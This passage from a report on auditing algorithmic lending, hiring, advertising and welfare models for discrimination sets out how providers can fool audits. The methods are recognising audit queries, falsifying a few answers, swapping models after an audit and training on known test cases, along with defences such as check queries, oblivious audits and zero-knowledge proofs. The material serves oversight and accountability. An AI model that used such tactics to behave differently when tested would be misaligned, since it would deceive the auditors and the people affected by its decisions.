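Each audited case fixes one decision, so at least N − B of the changes the lender wants to make are still possible. Each of these changes moves the gap by at least 1 ÷ s_max.

Suppose a lender approved 50% of one group of 500 people and 40% of another group of 500. It refused 250 people in the favoured group and approved 200 in the other, so N is 450. After an audit of 100 cases, the gap in approval rates can still rise by (450 − 100) ÷ 500 = 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80.

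This is true even if the auditor takes all 100 cases from those 450 people. Normally she can't, because she only learns whether the lender approved an applicant by asking about them. A random sample of 100 would include about 45 of the 450, and the gap could then reach about 0.91.

| Cases audited, out of 1,000 | Gap the lender can reach if the auditor chooses perfectly | Gap it can reach if she samples at random |
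|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

A perfectly chosen audit would also be a poor measurement, since a sample of refused people from one group and approved people from the other gives a badly wrong estimate of the gap. Verma and colleagues therefore derived a second bound for audits that must also estimate the gap accurately. If the auditor samples 50 people from each group and her estimate must be within 0.05 of the true gap, the lender can increase the gap by at least 0.785.

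All these figures are for a worst-case lender, one that has unlimited computing power, can deploy a model that produces any pattern of decisions, and wants the widest possible gap whatever this does to its profits. In the example, this lender would approve every unaudited applicant in one group and refuse every unaudited applicant in the other, regardless of who was likely to repay, which few lenders would want to do.

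Verma and colleagues also ran experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, searching for the most biased model that still gave the same answers to the audit. The increases in bias were consistently smaller than the bound, because these models can't produce every pattern of decisions. Auditing the cases closest to the decision boundary left less room for manipulation than auditing random ones, especially with neural networks.

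The game also allows the auditor only one audit. If she returned a year later with new applications and the lender answered truthfully, an ordinary random sample would reveal the new gap.

### Honest updates

Lenders also have good reasons to change their models. A model built in a stable market may predict badly in a volatile one, and a thorough audit can take months. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that manipulation-proof audits leave too little room for such changes. Yan and Zhang's approach requires about as many answers from the model as reconstructing it would, and a lender whose updated model must give all the same answers can hardly change anything. In the income example, ten answers fixed the decisions for all 1,000 applicants.

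Ajarra and Basu suggest that the lender tell the auditor which type of model it wants to use next. The auditor estimates the gap from the current model's answers, then looks for models of the new type with the same gap. The weaker version of this method requires the auditor to find only one such model, while the stronger version finds all of them so that the lender can choose. Some types of model are too flexible for either version to work.

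This helps lenders that announce their updates. It doesn't stop a lender from secretly switching models, because someone still has to confirm that the deployed model is on the auditor's list. It also relies on the lender having answered truthfully.

### False answers during the audit

A lender that recognises the auditor's queries can run its real model and alter a few of the answers before sending them. It doesn't have to build a second model or treat any customer differently. Companies in other industries have detected tests and behaved better during them, as "Emissions cheating and financial auditing as precedents" describes.

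A lender may need very few false answers to pass a fairness audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that changing one answer moves the measured gap by at most 1 ÷ n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. To hide an excess e over the permitted gap, the lender must therefore change at least e × n_min answers. In a balanced audit of 400 people, each group has 200, so hiding an excess of 0.01 takes two changed answers. If the smaller group had 40 people, two changed answers could hide an excess of 0.05.

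The auditor can try to catch this with check queries, which are applications for which she already knows the real model's answer, perhaps because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If m of the n answers are false and she has k check queries, her chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the lender can't tell a check query from the others. With perfect disguise (q = 1), 20 check queries would catch two false answers among 400 with a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. To catch them 90% of the time, she would need to know the true answers to 274 of the 400 applications, and she would then hardly need the lender's answers at all.

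Deeper access would help, as Goyal and colleagues found, but several proposals try to manage without it.

One auditing method tolerates false answers instead of detecting them. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, designed it to compare applicants from different groups. It can still estimate the gap between groups when a company falsifies answers to hide it, provided that each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false. This limit applies to every answer separately, so a lender would exceed it by always falsifying the same two decisive answers out of 400.

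### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor may also know roughly what an honest model would answer. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects and labels her own cases, such as posts that a moderation system clearly ought to allow. She submits them to the platform, counts how often its answers differ from her labels, and concludes that the platform is lying if the count exceeds a threshold set high enough to allow for an honest model's ordinary mistakes.

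An auditor must keep her labels secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, provided that such answers exist. A well-known public dataset therefore offers no protection, because the platform can know its labels too. A platform that doesn't know the labels does best to make its answers equal across the two groups while changing as few of them as possible. Existing software for making unfair models fairer does this, so a dishonest platform can run it on the audit answers and leave its real model unchanged.

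In their experiments, models predicted whether people in Minnesota had a job, or recognised features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. The platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was usually enough to conceal the model's whole gap. The researchers then set the auditor's threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000. The gap the platform could hide fell to zero for smiles, but stayed above zero in the other three set-ups even in the largest audits.

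The difference comes from how hard the tasks are. Good models rarely misjudge whether someone is smiling, so a few extra errors stand out, but they often misjudge whether someone has a job, so false answers can pass as ordinary mistakes. Lending is more like the employment task, because nobody can be sure who will repay, and refused applicants never get the chance to show that they would have.

According to the theory, the auditor also has no chance of detecting the manipulation with this method if her labels show no gap between the groups, because equalising the groups brings the platform's answers closer to what she expects.

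An auditor's private knowledge helps only against false answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can still change its model after a one-time audit and call for continuous auditing.

### Comparing two sources

An auditor can check a platform's answers without knowing the correct ones if she can find out what it tells other people. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* describes an auditor who queries the official audit interface and also collects results from the public website as an ordinary user would. If the two sources disagree about the same case, the platform may be lying to her.

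In practice the sources may not record the same things. A recruitment platform's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public website receives only a CV with a name on it. The auditor then has to guess gender from first names, and her wrong guesses produce mismatches even when the platform is honest. She can accuse the platform of manipulation only if there are more mismatches than her wrong guesses would explain.

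The paper tests this on the Adult-Income dataset, with first names added to the records. The simulated model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men, and the auditor required at least 80%. The platform passed by changing 32% of its unfavourable answers about women to favourable ones. An auditor who saw only the audit interface would have found nothing wrong. Another auditor cross-checked 127 of her 750 queries, using a rule that guessed gender from French first names with 94.2% accuracy. She had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation and a 5% chance of accusing an honest platform. Cross-checking more queries would have improved detection but left her fewer for measuring the gap between women and men.

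This defence assumes that the platform doesn't recognise the auditor on its public website, so she may have to disguise her visits. She also has to estimate the accuracy of her guesses from independent data, such as a census. If the platform supplies that figure, it can understate it enough to make its own false answers look like the auditor's mistakes.

The comparison is meant to detect false answers. If the auditor kept collecting results from the public website after the audit, she could also detect a later switch to another model, because the results would come from whichever model was then in use.

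### Hiding which answers count

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes an oblivious audit, in which the lender doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will read:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a long list of candidate cases.
2. The lender answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic record, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers, without the lender learning which ones she took.
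4. She calculates the gap from the answers she retrieved.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval. The auditor makes a list with a 1 in the position of the answer she wants and a 0 everywhere else, and encrypts it. The lender multiplies its table of answers by the encrypted list, which it can't read, and returns the result. The auditor decrypts the result to get the one answer she asked for. A retrieval from a one-gigabyte table took about 0.12 seconds. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a lender worried about trade secrets.

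The lender can no longer concentrate its false answers on the audited cases, so it has to reduce the gap across the whole list. It has to do so by more than the rule requires, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full list.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. In their example, the auditor retrieves half of the list, and each of her 50 check queries has an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

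| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

An oblivious audit doubles the share of answers that a dishonest provider must falsify to be confident of passing, and the chance of detection depends on this share. The number of false answers rises about fourfold, but that overstates the improvement because the list is also twice as long as in an ordinary audit. The share doubles because the provider must remove its gap across the list completely, whereas in an ordinary audit it only has to halve the gap. A provider willing to risk failing could halve the gap across the list too. It would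 then falsify the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit and be no easier to catch, but it would fail the fairness test about half the time. An oblivious audit therefore makes a dishonest provider choose between a higher risk of failing and a higher risk of detection.

Check queries can achieve little in the social media case, where the gap is small (0.8 percentage points) and one group makes up only 8% of the list. Hiding the gap takes so few false answers that 50 check queries almost always miss them.

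Oblivious audits still need check queries, because the lender may have committed to false answers. The lender also knows the candidate list and can answer fairly for everyone on it while treating other people differently, so the list has to represent its real customers. The auditor would not need a list if the lender ran its model on encrypted applications, but this is still too slow and cumbersome for most uses.

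The method is designed to stop false answers, but the commitment could also limit how far the lender can change its model after the audit. If the auditor may return at any time and compare the new model with any of the committed answers, the lender has to keep to the whole list, not just the cases in the first audit. In the example with two groups of 500, a random audit of 100 let the gap reach 0.91. If those 100 came from a committed random list of 400, the gap could reach only about 0.64.

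Zero-knowledge proofs (explained in "Fixing the model and the explanation method in advance") could address both false answers and switching models after the audit. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) uses them to check that the answers customers receive come from the model that passed the audit.

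## Fixing the model and the explanation method in advance

Many of the manipulations described so far depend on the lender making a choice after it knows which result it wants. It picks the reference group after refusing the applicant, or replaces the model after passing the audit. A regulator could require the lender to make these choices earlier and only once.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one run of an explanation method shows no use of race for 95% of lawful lenders and 50% of discriminating ones. A lawful lender is then 1.9 times as likely as a discriminating one to get a clean report. If lenders may run the method five times, with independent results, and submit the most favorable one, 97% of discriminating lenders and nearly every lawful one will have a clean report. The ratio falls to about 1.03. Limiting lenders to a single run would make the report useful again, though not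 strong evidence.

A lender can fix four things in advance, and each leaves it some freedom:

| Fixed in advance | What the lender can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation algorithm and settings | Try several methods on one refusal and send the blandest result | Build a model that looks innocent to the chosen method |
| Reference dataset | Pick a comparison group to suit each applicant | Pick one group that flatters its decisions overall |
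| Model version | Show the auditor one model and use another | Use a discriminating model for everyone |
| Search for the model | Train thousands of models and keep the one that refuses a particular person | Search in private first, or file a very vague plan |

### The method and the reference dataset

A regulator can fix the algorithm by specifying it in a rule, including the number of altered copies that LIME makes and the random seed that determines them. An inspector with access to the model can then repeat the calculation and disprove a false claim such as "Income contributed −17.5 points". The lender can't explain the discrepancy by saying it used different settings, because the rule specifies them.

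Who chooses the settings matters, because a lender that picks its own reference group can try dozens on past refusals before committing to one. When the lender's score was income plus area, SHAP attributed none of the refusal to area if the reference group came from areas like the applicant's own. If most refused applicants live in similar areas, the lender could commit to such a group permanently, and area would hardly ever appear in its refusal letters.

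An explanation method is also easier to deceive if the lender knows in advance which one will be used. Slack and colleagues built some of their classifiers to fool LIME and others to fool SHAP. A regulator could make deception harder by approving several methods and choosing one at random after the lender has fixed its model.

### Committing to a model

A cryptographic commitment fixes the model without publishing it:

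1. The lender puts the model's parameters and a secret random number into a public function, which returns a short string of characters.
2. It gives the string to the regulator or publishes it.
3. Later, an inspector who receives the parameters and the random number repeats the calculation and compares the strings.

The string reveals nothing about the model, and the lender can't feasibly find a different model that produces the same string. But the lender could still commit to one model and use another to decide applications. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to give each decision its own proof that the committed model produced it.

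With such proofs, a lender can't secretly switch models after an audit, so the auditor can use an ordinary random sample to make an estimate that stays valid. Even an honest update to the model requires a new commitment and a new audit.

### Registering the search

Committing to the final model doesn't prevent soft manipulation, because it leaves no record of the models the lender discarded. Pre-registration is meant to prevent it. Clinical trial researchers commonly file their analysis plan before they start, which stops them from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. A lender's plan could list the data, the types of model, the settings it will try and the rule for choosing among the results. Chou and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Joshua Kroll, called procedural regularity, under which developers would commit to their whole development procedure before any training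 or evaluation.

The selection rule is the most important part of the plan. Suppose a lender trains 2,000 models, 200 of which are accurate and would refuse an applicant who is suing it. If the plan requires the model with the lowest Brier score, the lender has no choice, but if it requires only "a model with good performance", the lender can pick any of the 200. An auditor also needs the training data and code, because she has to repeat the search to confirm that it produced the disclosed model.

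Before registering a plan, a lender might privately test different settings and choose the ones that produce the explanations it wants. Because it has held its own data for years, the filing date alone proves little. The plan would be more convincing if it depended on something the lender couldn't have known, such as a random seed that the regulator draws after the filing. A plan filed before a particular person applied can't have been designed against her, although it may have been designed against people like her.

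### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

An inspector must see the model to open a commitment, and an applicant will rarely be allowed to see it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. In many modern systems, the lender writes each step of the calculation as an equation, hides the secret values in commitments, and combines the equations so that a checker can test them all at a random point. If any step were wrong, the test would almost certainly fail.

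Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied this to LIME, as a response to Bordt and colleagues' argument:

1. The bank commits to its model and to a secret random number. It also publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. The applicant sends her application and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers and uses the sum to generate the altered copies of her application.
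4. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed the procedure.
5. Her computer checks the proof.

Because neither side controls the sum, the bank can't rerun LIME until it gets a result it likes. Proving every step of LIME's search for the best-fitting formula would be slow, so the bank proves only that its final formula is close to the best one.

The tests used income and credit data and neural networks with two layers of 16 units, or fewer than 1,000 parameters. A proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Standard LIME reveals little about applicants far from the cut-off, because all the altered copies get the same decision. A variant that first searches for the nearest change of decision and explains the model there took almost five minutes per proof.

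### Proving that a model is fair

A lender can also use zero-knowledge proofs to support a claim about fairness without giving an explanation. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate stating a distance, ε. The certificate guarantees that anyone whose non-sensitive entries are within ε of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their sex or other sensitive entries. For each possible value of the sensitive entries, the system finds a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of decision, then reports the smallest bound. On the German Credit data, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average. The networks were tiny (one had hidden layers of 8 and 2 units), and the method may be impractical for very large ones.

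These certificates are a poor measure of discrimination. A model that ignored sex would still give a tiny ε to an applicant just below the cut-off, because slightly more income would change the decision. A lender that discriminated through postcode could issue certificates with a large ε, because postcode would count as an ordinary entry.

*OATH* (2024), also titled *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, proves fairness between groups. Customers exchange about as much data with the provider as they would without proofs. A later audit checks a sample of past answers, and the sample stays roughly the same size however many answers the provider has given. The system was 1,343 times faster than earlier fairness proofs for neural networks, and it worked on networks with tens of millions of parameters. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a bound on unfairness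 from the model's parameters, so it doesn't have to prove the model's answers person by person. For a model with 47 million parameters, this took 343 seconds.

Fairness proofs now exist for models tens of thousands of times larger than the networks in the LIME experiments. But as Godinot and colleagues note, cryptographic audits typically need the provider's active cooperation, so a regulator would probably have to make them compulsory.

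### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows only that the lender did a calculation correctly, and the calculation may reveal nothing useful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a lender from training a model to give biased decisions and innocent-looking explanations. If the lender committed to a model that fooled LIME, the applicant would receive a valid proof of a misleading explanation. In the income-and-area example, a proof that the lender had computed SHAP correctly would be valid whichever reference group it used.

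The lender could also prove that it trained the committed model on the committed data, but it chooses the data. Luck and colleagues show how an insurer could exploit this if it knew the auditor's test cases. The insurer takes those cases with their correct answers, surrounds each with near-copies labelled "refuse", and trains a decision tree on the result. The tree classifies every test case correctly but labels almost everyone else "refuse". In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% on new cases from the same population. The insurer's proofs would still be valid, because it followed the training procedure.

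The remedy is for the insurer to commit to its model before the auditor draws the test cases, and for the auditor to draw them independently of the model and its training data. Once the insurer has seen the cases, the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next model. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine systems and found six at least partly vulnerable to this attack. They classify FairProof and OATH as resistant to it.

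Proofs can also make some explanations more informative. Günther and colleagues found that an auditor learns nothing from SHAP if the model could be any decision tree, but can learn something if the trees are known to be shallow. A lender could in principle prove that its committed trees are shallow without revealing them.

The same is true of the counterfactuals in *XAudit*, which reduced the number of queries an audit needed only if the provider was honest. The lender would have to prove that no application closer to the applicant's than the counterfactual it gave would be approved. FairProof already proves something similar for tiny networks, that the decision stays the same within a certain distance of an input.

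### When the regulator chooses the explanation

A regulator can avoid many of these problems by deciding for itself what the lender must show. Blattner and colleagues worked out what it should ask for if it can't take in the whole model. Their model of regulation has three steps:

1. The regulator decides whether to allow only simple models or complex ones too. If it allows complex models, it names a few inputs and sets the weight that each must have in a summary of the model.
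2. The lender trains the most accurate model that meets these conditions.
3. The regulator checks the summary, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on the named inputs.

The lender then follows the regulator on the named inputs and does what it likes with the rest:

score = (regulator's weights × named inputs) + lender's preferred remainder

A simple model has no remainder, so the regulator controls it completely, but it ignores most of the information about each borrower. To compare the two policies, let L be the model that the lender would ideally build and R the one that the regulator would want. The regulator does better by allowing complex models if

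error in summarising (L − R) < error in summarising R

where the error is the average squared difference left by the best linear formula on a few inputs. Suppose that the best simple model misses R by 9 on this measure. If the summary captures most of the disagreement between lender and regulator, leaving an error of 1, the regulator should allow complex models. If the disagreement is so large and scattered across so many inputs that the summary leaves an error of 12, the regulator should insist on a simple model.

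Some disagreements can be resolved without restricting the choice of model. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those in the sample used by its diagnostic software vendor. If the disease affects similar patients in the same way everywhere, and there are enough data, one flexible model can make the best prediction for every patient, which suits both the hospital and the vendor. Requiring a simple model would create a conflict between them, because the best compromise would then depend on which patients matter most.

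The inequality also shows that the regulator should name the inputs that best describe L − R, whereas a general-purpose summary uses those that best describe the scores overall. A regulator worried about unequal lending should name the inputs that best predict a borrower's group, even if they matter less for predicting repayment.

Blattner and colleagues ran their test on credit-bureau data for people who opened a credit card in 2012, and inferred minority status from names and addresses. Each summary had five inputs. The general-purpose summary relied mostly on late payments and debt collection, while the targeted one included average card limits and signs that borrowers paid off their cards. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

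| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general-purpose summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The paper's introduction reports that a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but the detailed results show the larger reductions given here. The complex models still did better on both measures when the regulator set conditions on their summaries.

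Although approval rates were equal under the targeted summary, the average predicted chance of repayment was still 4.0 percentage points higher for non-minority borrowers. The gap was 10.1 points without regulation and 3.5 points under the regulator's simple model. A lender that used these predictions to set interest rates could still charge minority borrowers more.

Targeting made less difference when the regulator worried about recessions. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected card applicants would all default in a bad economy and repay in a good one. The prediction error in the bad economy was 0.1778 for the unregulated model, 0.1564 with a general-purpose summary and 0.1555 with a targeted one. Both summaries used similar inputs, because a history of credit problems also helped identify the people who would default in a recession.

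These results don't justify relying on SHAP or other standard tools. In the 2024 version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues warn that regulation based on a model's average behaviour, as standard explanation tools describe it, will generally be inefficient. Their own approach is also hard for a regulator to apply, because the regulator has to know what weights to require. In the experiment, those weights came from a model trained on the same data as the lender's, and a real regulator would need that data or something close to it. The regulator would also need assurance that the summary described the model in use, which a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof could in principle provide.

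### When to check

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that the period between training and deployment is a particularly good time to regulate. A rule that applies before training, such as a ban on certain inputs, can't take account of what the data show. A rule about results can punish a lender for bad luck. The 2021 version of Blattner and colleagues' paper gives the example of a lender that refuses all risky applicants in case a recession makes its record look bad. A trained model can be tested before it affects anyone, whereas nobody can fully write down a human loan officer's policy in advance.

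Testing every model before release is expensive, so Gillis and colleagues also consider setting a rule for that stage and checking compliance only if something goes wrong. The lender would have to keep its old models. A commitment would let the regulator confirm years later that it has received the original model file. The regulator could then rerun old applications with that model to see whether the decisions match.

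## Testing decisions and outcomes instead of explanations

An auditor can rerun a lender's old applications with an entry changed, such as the applicant's race, and see whether the decision changes. This is called an interventional test, and it doesn't require the lender to give reasons. (Researchers can also change a model's internal parts, as "Interpretability findings as evidence that an AI model is safe" describes.) Other tests leave the applications unchanged and compare outcomes for real groups of people.

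### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the auditor writes applications in pairs that are identical except for one attribute, submits both and records the answers. Suppose the first applicant in each of 1,000 pairs is white and the second is Black, with these invented results:

| | Second accepted | Second refused |
|---|---|---|
| First accepted | 480 | 60 |
| First refused | 30 | 430 |

In 910 pairs both applicants got the same answer, which doesn't help to show whom the lender favours. If it favours nobody, each of the other 90 pairs is as likely to go one way as the other, so the auditor should expect about 45 of each. McNemar's statistic measures the departure from an even split:

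(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this high in roughly one audit in 600. The auditor can conclude that the lender favours white applicants by about 3 percentage points on applications like these.

A lender can also use race without favouring either group overall. If the 90 pairs had split 45 to 45, the statistic would be zero. But if the lender's model always gives the same answer to the same application, race would still have changed the decision in all 90. Human recruiters are less consistent, and one might reject the second application because the job has been filled, so an auditor who tests people needs many pairs.

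For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent nearly 84,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per company and aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job. One application in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They randomised the other details. Black names reduced the chance that an employer would make contact within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% to 23%.

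The gap varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method expected to wrongly flag about one of them. Men and women had equal chances on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

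The study measured only first contact, so it could have missed discrimination at interviews. Kline and colleagues also doubt that such statistics would win a lawsuit on their own, though the statistics could help a regulator decide which companies to investigate.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same design to 14 language models, telling each to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (McNemar statistic of about 186). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be chance given how many models the study tested.

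Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, so the gap greatly understates how often names mattered. Results also changed between versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, so an employer that switches models needs a new audit. Even an employer using a model from the study may need its own audit, because its screening software could give the model different instructions.

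### What a changed name leaves out

An auditor who changes only the name on a résumé can miss discrimination that works through other entries. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". An auditor who only replaced John with Joan would not have found this penalty.

The auditor can change other signals as well, but only those she thinks of. Kline and colleagues listed a gay and lesbian student club on some applications and an academic or political club on others, to separate the effect of this particular club from the effect of belonging to any club. They found no significant penalty. Changing a name can also change more than the auditor intends, since names can suggest social class as well as race, and a gap between names may reflect both.

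The wording of the rest of the test can also hide or reveal a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements given to language models. Inclusive wording gave non-white candidates an advantage, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. An auditor who used only one kind of advertisement would have reported only one of these biases.

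### Simulated users and live platforms

The fictitious applicants in the employer study were simulated users. Each had an email address, a phone number, a school and a work history, and applied through the company's ordinary website. An auditor who works this way tests whatever the company really uses, including its staff, and doesn't need the company's permission. She can therefore avoid being shown a different model from the one customers get.

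But the company may notice that it is being tested. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs and never used the same name twice at one company, but they still had to drop companies from later rounds because of new technical barriers on some job websites. Simulated users are also less convincing when a system relies on a person's history. A social media platform may choose advertisements using years of activity, which a new account lacks.

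To avoid this problem, an auditor can advertise to real users and change the advertisement. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, did this on Meta's platform:

1. They paired a for-profit college, where many students were Black, with a public college where few were.
2. They ran similar advertisements for both at the same time, with the same audience and a budget of $50 each.
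3. They compared the Black share of the people who saw each one.

Meta reports viewers' region but not their race. The researchers used voter records to build audiences of 15,000 Black people from one set of regions and 15,000 white people from another, so a viewer's region revealed their race. They then repeated each experiment with the regions swapped.

Anything that affects both advertisements equally, such as who is online, cancels out in the comparison. The for-profit college's advertisement reached a larger share of Black users in all six experiments with neutral pictures, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The difference grew when the researchers used the colleges' own style of advertisement, with students' faces. In another test, 52% of those who saw an advertisement for DeVry University were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University. If 1,500 people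 had seen each one, that difference would be about 4.4 standard errors, above the 1.64 that the researchers required.

This is good evidence that Meta's system delivered the two advertisements differently by race, but not that race was the reason. The colleges also differed in how well people knew them, for example. The researchers chose colleges that were easy to get into and offered online courses, which reduces such differences without removing them. They also relied on Meta's own reports of who saw each advertisement.

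Regulators have acted on tests like these. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) reports that an earlier outside audit gave the US Justice Department a starting point for its lawsuit against Meta. In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness posted real job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. In one set of tests, men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses.

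In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the results before the institute covered several countries, and that men made up 90.9% of viewers of ads for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% for stereotypically female ones. Global Witness did not have to show how the algorithm worked, because the presumption left Meta to account for these results. France's rights watchdog also found indirect discrimination in October 2025, in a ruling that Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

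### Group rates and altered records

An auditor who compares the decision rates of real groups will pick up the effects of every proxy, including those she hasn't thought of, but also legitimate differences between the groups. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports used both group rates and altered records to study a model that Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the model combined 315 entries about each person into a risk score. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores.

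The journalists obtained the model file through public records requests. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in the code of a web page of charts. With both, the journalists could compare the scores of real men and women, then make two copies of the data, one with everybody recorded as a man and the other as a woman. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from the gender entry.

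The two methods gave different answers. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists recorded everybody as having one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other entries that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Real women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing only the gender entry from man to woman raised scores by almost 0.02. In an artificial dataset that imitated the real one, the model flagged men slightly more often, even though being recorded as a woman raised a person's score. An auditor who looked only at group rates in that dataset would have thought that the model was harsher on men.

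Braun and colleagues dealt with proxies by changing several related entries at once. About 20 entries concerned language, and the same people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when recorded as having poor Dutch as when recorded as having good Dutch.

Altered records can describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as somebody over 60 with a young child. A model's score for such a person may be close to arbitrary, because its training data included nobody similar. An auditor can leave out combinations that never occur among real people, but then has fewer cases to test. The same problem arises with real records from rare groups. Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27, and age was the model's most important input.

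Rotterdam had written code to check for over-represented groups but told Lighthouse Reports it had never run the code. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

### Later outcomes

Differences in scores could reflect real differences in risk. To find out, an auditor would compare later outcomes, such as how often investigators found fraud among the men and the women the model flagged. Rotterdam withheld these outcomes, citing privacy, so Braun and colleagues couldn't make the comparison.

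A lender's auditor could compare how often approved borrowers from different groups repay. If one group repays more often, the lender may have held it to a higher standard. But this inference can be wrong when the groups contain different mixtures of risk. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment from group A and 85% from group B. Half of the approved applicants in group A have an 80% chance and half have a 98% chance, for an average of 89%. Everyone approved in group B has an 87% chance. Group B repays less often, so the lender appears to have been lenient towards it, despite holding it to the stricter standard. The auditor should compare people who only just qualified, but she needs their scores to find them.

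Error rates can also mislead. Braun and colleagues cite ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. That is a serious harm to the people concerned, but it doesn't show that the tool applied a different standard to each group. Here is an invented tool whose labels mean the same thing for both groups:

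| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later re-arrested | 50 | 30 |
| Labelled high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Re-arrested among those labelled high-risk | 42 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk, among those not re-arrested | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

A high-risk label means a 70% chance of re-arrest in either group, but harmless defendants in group A are four times as likely to receive one as those in the other group. An auditor who reports only one of these comparisons can make the tool look fair or unfair, depending on which she chooses. She should report both and say which kind of unfairness the law prohibits.

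Recorded outcomes may be biased. If Rotterdam's investigators had concentrated on one group, they would have found more fraud there whether or not that group cheated more.

### Searching for a fairer model

A lender can defend a gap in approval rates by arguing that no accurate model avoids it. An auditor with the training data can test this defence by training many models, keeping those that predict about as well as the lender's, and checking whether any has a smaller gap. If one does, the lender can no longer claim that accuracy requires the gap. Chou and colleagues showed that a provider can exploit the variety of equally accurate models against one person, but this test would use that variety to help applicants.

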